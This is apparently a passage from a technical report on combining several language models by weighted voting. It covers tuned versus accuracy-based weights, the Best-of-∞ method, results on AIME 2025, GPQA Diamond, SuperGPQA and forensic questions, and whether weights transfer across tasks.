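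Weights chosen separately for each pair of models also worked on new questions. Ali repeatedly split the SuperGPQA questions, choosing the weights on 40% and testing them on the other 60%. The chosen weights beat the stronger model alone by 0.51 points on average, while equal weights trailed it by 0.77 points. These are tuned weights, since Ali chose them from the two models' joint record.

On the forensic questions, the two models did best together when the weaker one had a small weight. Qwen3.6-27B alone was right on 31.1% and Gemma-4-31B on 22.4%. Giving Gemma's answers between a twelfth and a sixth of the weight of Qwen's raised accuracy to 32.7%. At those weights, Gemma's answers could break ties among Qwen's but not overrule Qwen's answers when they all agreed. Weighting in proportion to accuracy would give Gemma 72% of Qwen's weight, and the pair lost half a point both at two thirds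 and at equal weights. The gain from the small weights came from only two questions, so it could be chance.

### Weights for an unlimited number of answers

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, simplify the search for weights by imagining that each model answers every question infinitely many times, which removes chance from the vote. If one model gives an answer 30% of the time and another gives it 10% of the time, equal weights give that answer a 20% share, and the answer with the largest share wins. For each question, the right answer wins within a certain region of the possible weights. The best weights lie where the most regions overlap, and standard optimisation software can find them for about ten models and a thousand questions.

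Using only the most accurate model is always best with a single answer per question, but a mixture of models can do better with many answers. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reached 90.0% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition, and Phi-4-reasoning reached 83.3%. A mixture of the two with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 reached 93.3%, which is one more problem than GPT-OSS-20B solved alone. On that problem, Phi-4-reasoning gave the right answer 30% of the time, more often than any other answer, while GPT-OSS-20B gave it 16.5% of the time and gave one wrong answer more often.

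A model's accuracy on a single answer can be a poor basis for its weight in such a vote. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B and MetaStone-S1-32B are right 74.4% and 74.7% of the time with one answer, but reach 90.0% and 80.0% with unlimited answers. MetaStone's mistakes are more often its most common answer to a question, and repetition can't correct those. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) gives a similar example from a test of whether two questions have the same meaning. A mixture of three models was 0.05 points less accurate than Phi-4-mini with one answer, but an estimated 4.6 points more accurate with five votes.

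Tuned weights can also differ greatly from accuracy weights. On GPQA Diamond, five models had accuracies between 69.2% and 73.2% with unlimited answers, so accuracy weights would have been almost equal, but the tuned weights gave three of the models 95% of the total. Komiyama and colleagues fitted these weights to the same questions they report results on, which inflates the results. In a test of how much data the weights need, weights fitted to five AIME 2025 problems came close to the best single model, but the 30 problems used for scoring included those five.

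### Does accuracy carry over to another task?

Users often know a model's accuracy on a public benchmark but not on their own task. Ali's data show how well one predicts the other, because they cover the same ten models on all three tests. The table gives the accuracy of five of these models, using the most common of 24 answers.

| Model | SuperGPQA | GPQA Diamond | Digital forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
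| Gemma-4-31B | 69.0% | 88.1% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.9% | 86.1% | 31.1% |
| DiffusionGemma-26B | 54.9% | 71.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 50.7% | 65.7% | 13.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 49.5% | 69.4% | 0.0% |

The rank correlation across all ten models is 0.96 between the two science tests and 0.72 between SuperGPQA and the forensic questions. GPT-OSS-20B's most common answer was never right on the forensic questions, yet weights based on SuperGPQA accuracy would give it 73% as much weight there as Qwen3.6-27B. It left 97% of those questions unanswered, so it would do little harm in a vote that ignored blanks.

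Outdated weights reduce accuracy more when they let one model decide every case. Suppose three independent models are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time on a two-option benchmark. Log-odds weights based on these accuracies let the first model decide every case. If the models' accuracies on the user's own task are instead 60%, 75% and 75%, the weighted vote is right 60% of the time, while a majority vote is right 79% of the time.

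The best model can also differ between tests in the same benchmark collection. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) estimates the reliability of small models without using known answers and combines them in a weighted vote. The vote beat Qwen-3B, the best model overall, by 20.0 points on GSM8K, 2.2 on MMLU and almost nothing on two other tests. On GSM8K, a mathematics test, Qwen-3B scored 57.5% and OLMo2-1B scored 74.2%. Most of the 20-point gain could therefore have come from using OLMo2-1B for mathematics.

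Komiyama and colleagues tested whether weights transfer between tests by fitting them on AIME 2024 and using them on AIME 2025. They tried all 165 combinations of three models out of eleven. The weighted vote matched or beat the best of its three models in 106 combinations and did worse in the other 59. These conditions favour transfer, since the two tests are the same competition a year apart. Komiyama and colleagues don't report how equal weights did on the same combinations.

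Calibration can fail when the difficulty of the questions changes. *SCOPE* (2026) sets a threshold for accepting a language model's judgement of which of two answers is better, aiming for at most 10% of accepted judgements to be wrong. Thresholds set on one benchmark kept errors within that limit on another of similar difficulty. When the threshold came from an easier benchmark, up to 20% of accepted judgements were wrong.

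Yu and colleagues recommend recalibrating after any change of model, prompt or type of question. Their method needs 50 to 100 questions with known answers to estimate the correlation between a model's answers. Accuracy weights need more questions than that. With 100 questions, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 70% of the time has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, which is larger than the four-point gap between the best and worst of the five models that Komiyama and colleagues combined on GPQA Diamond.
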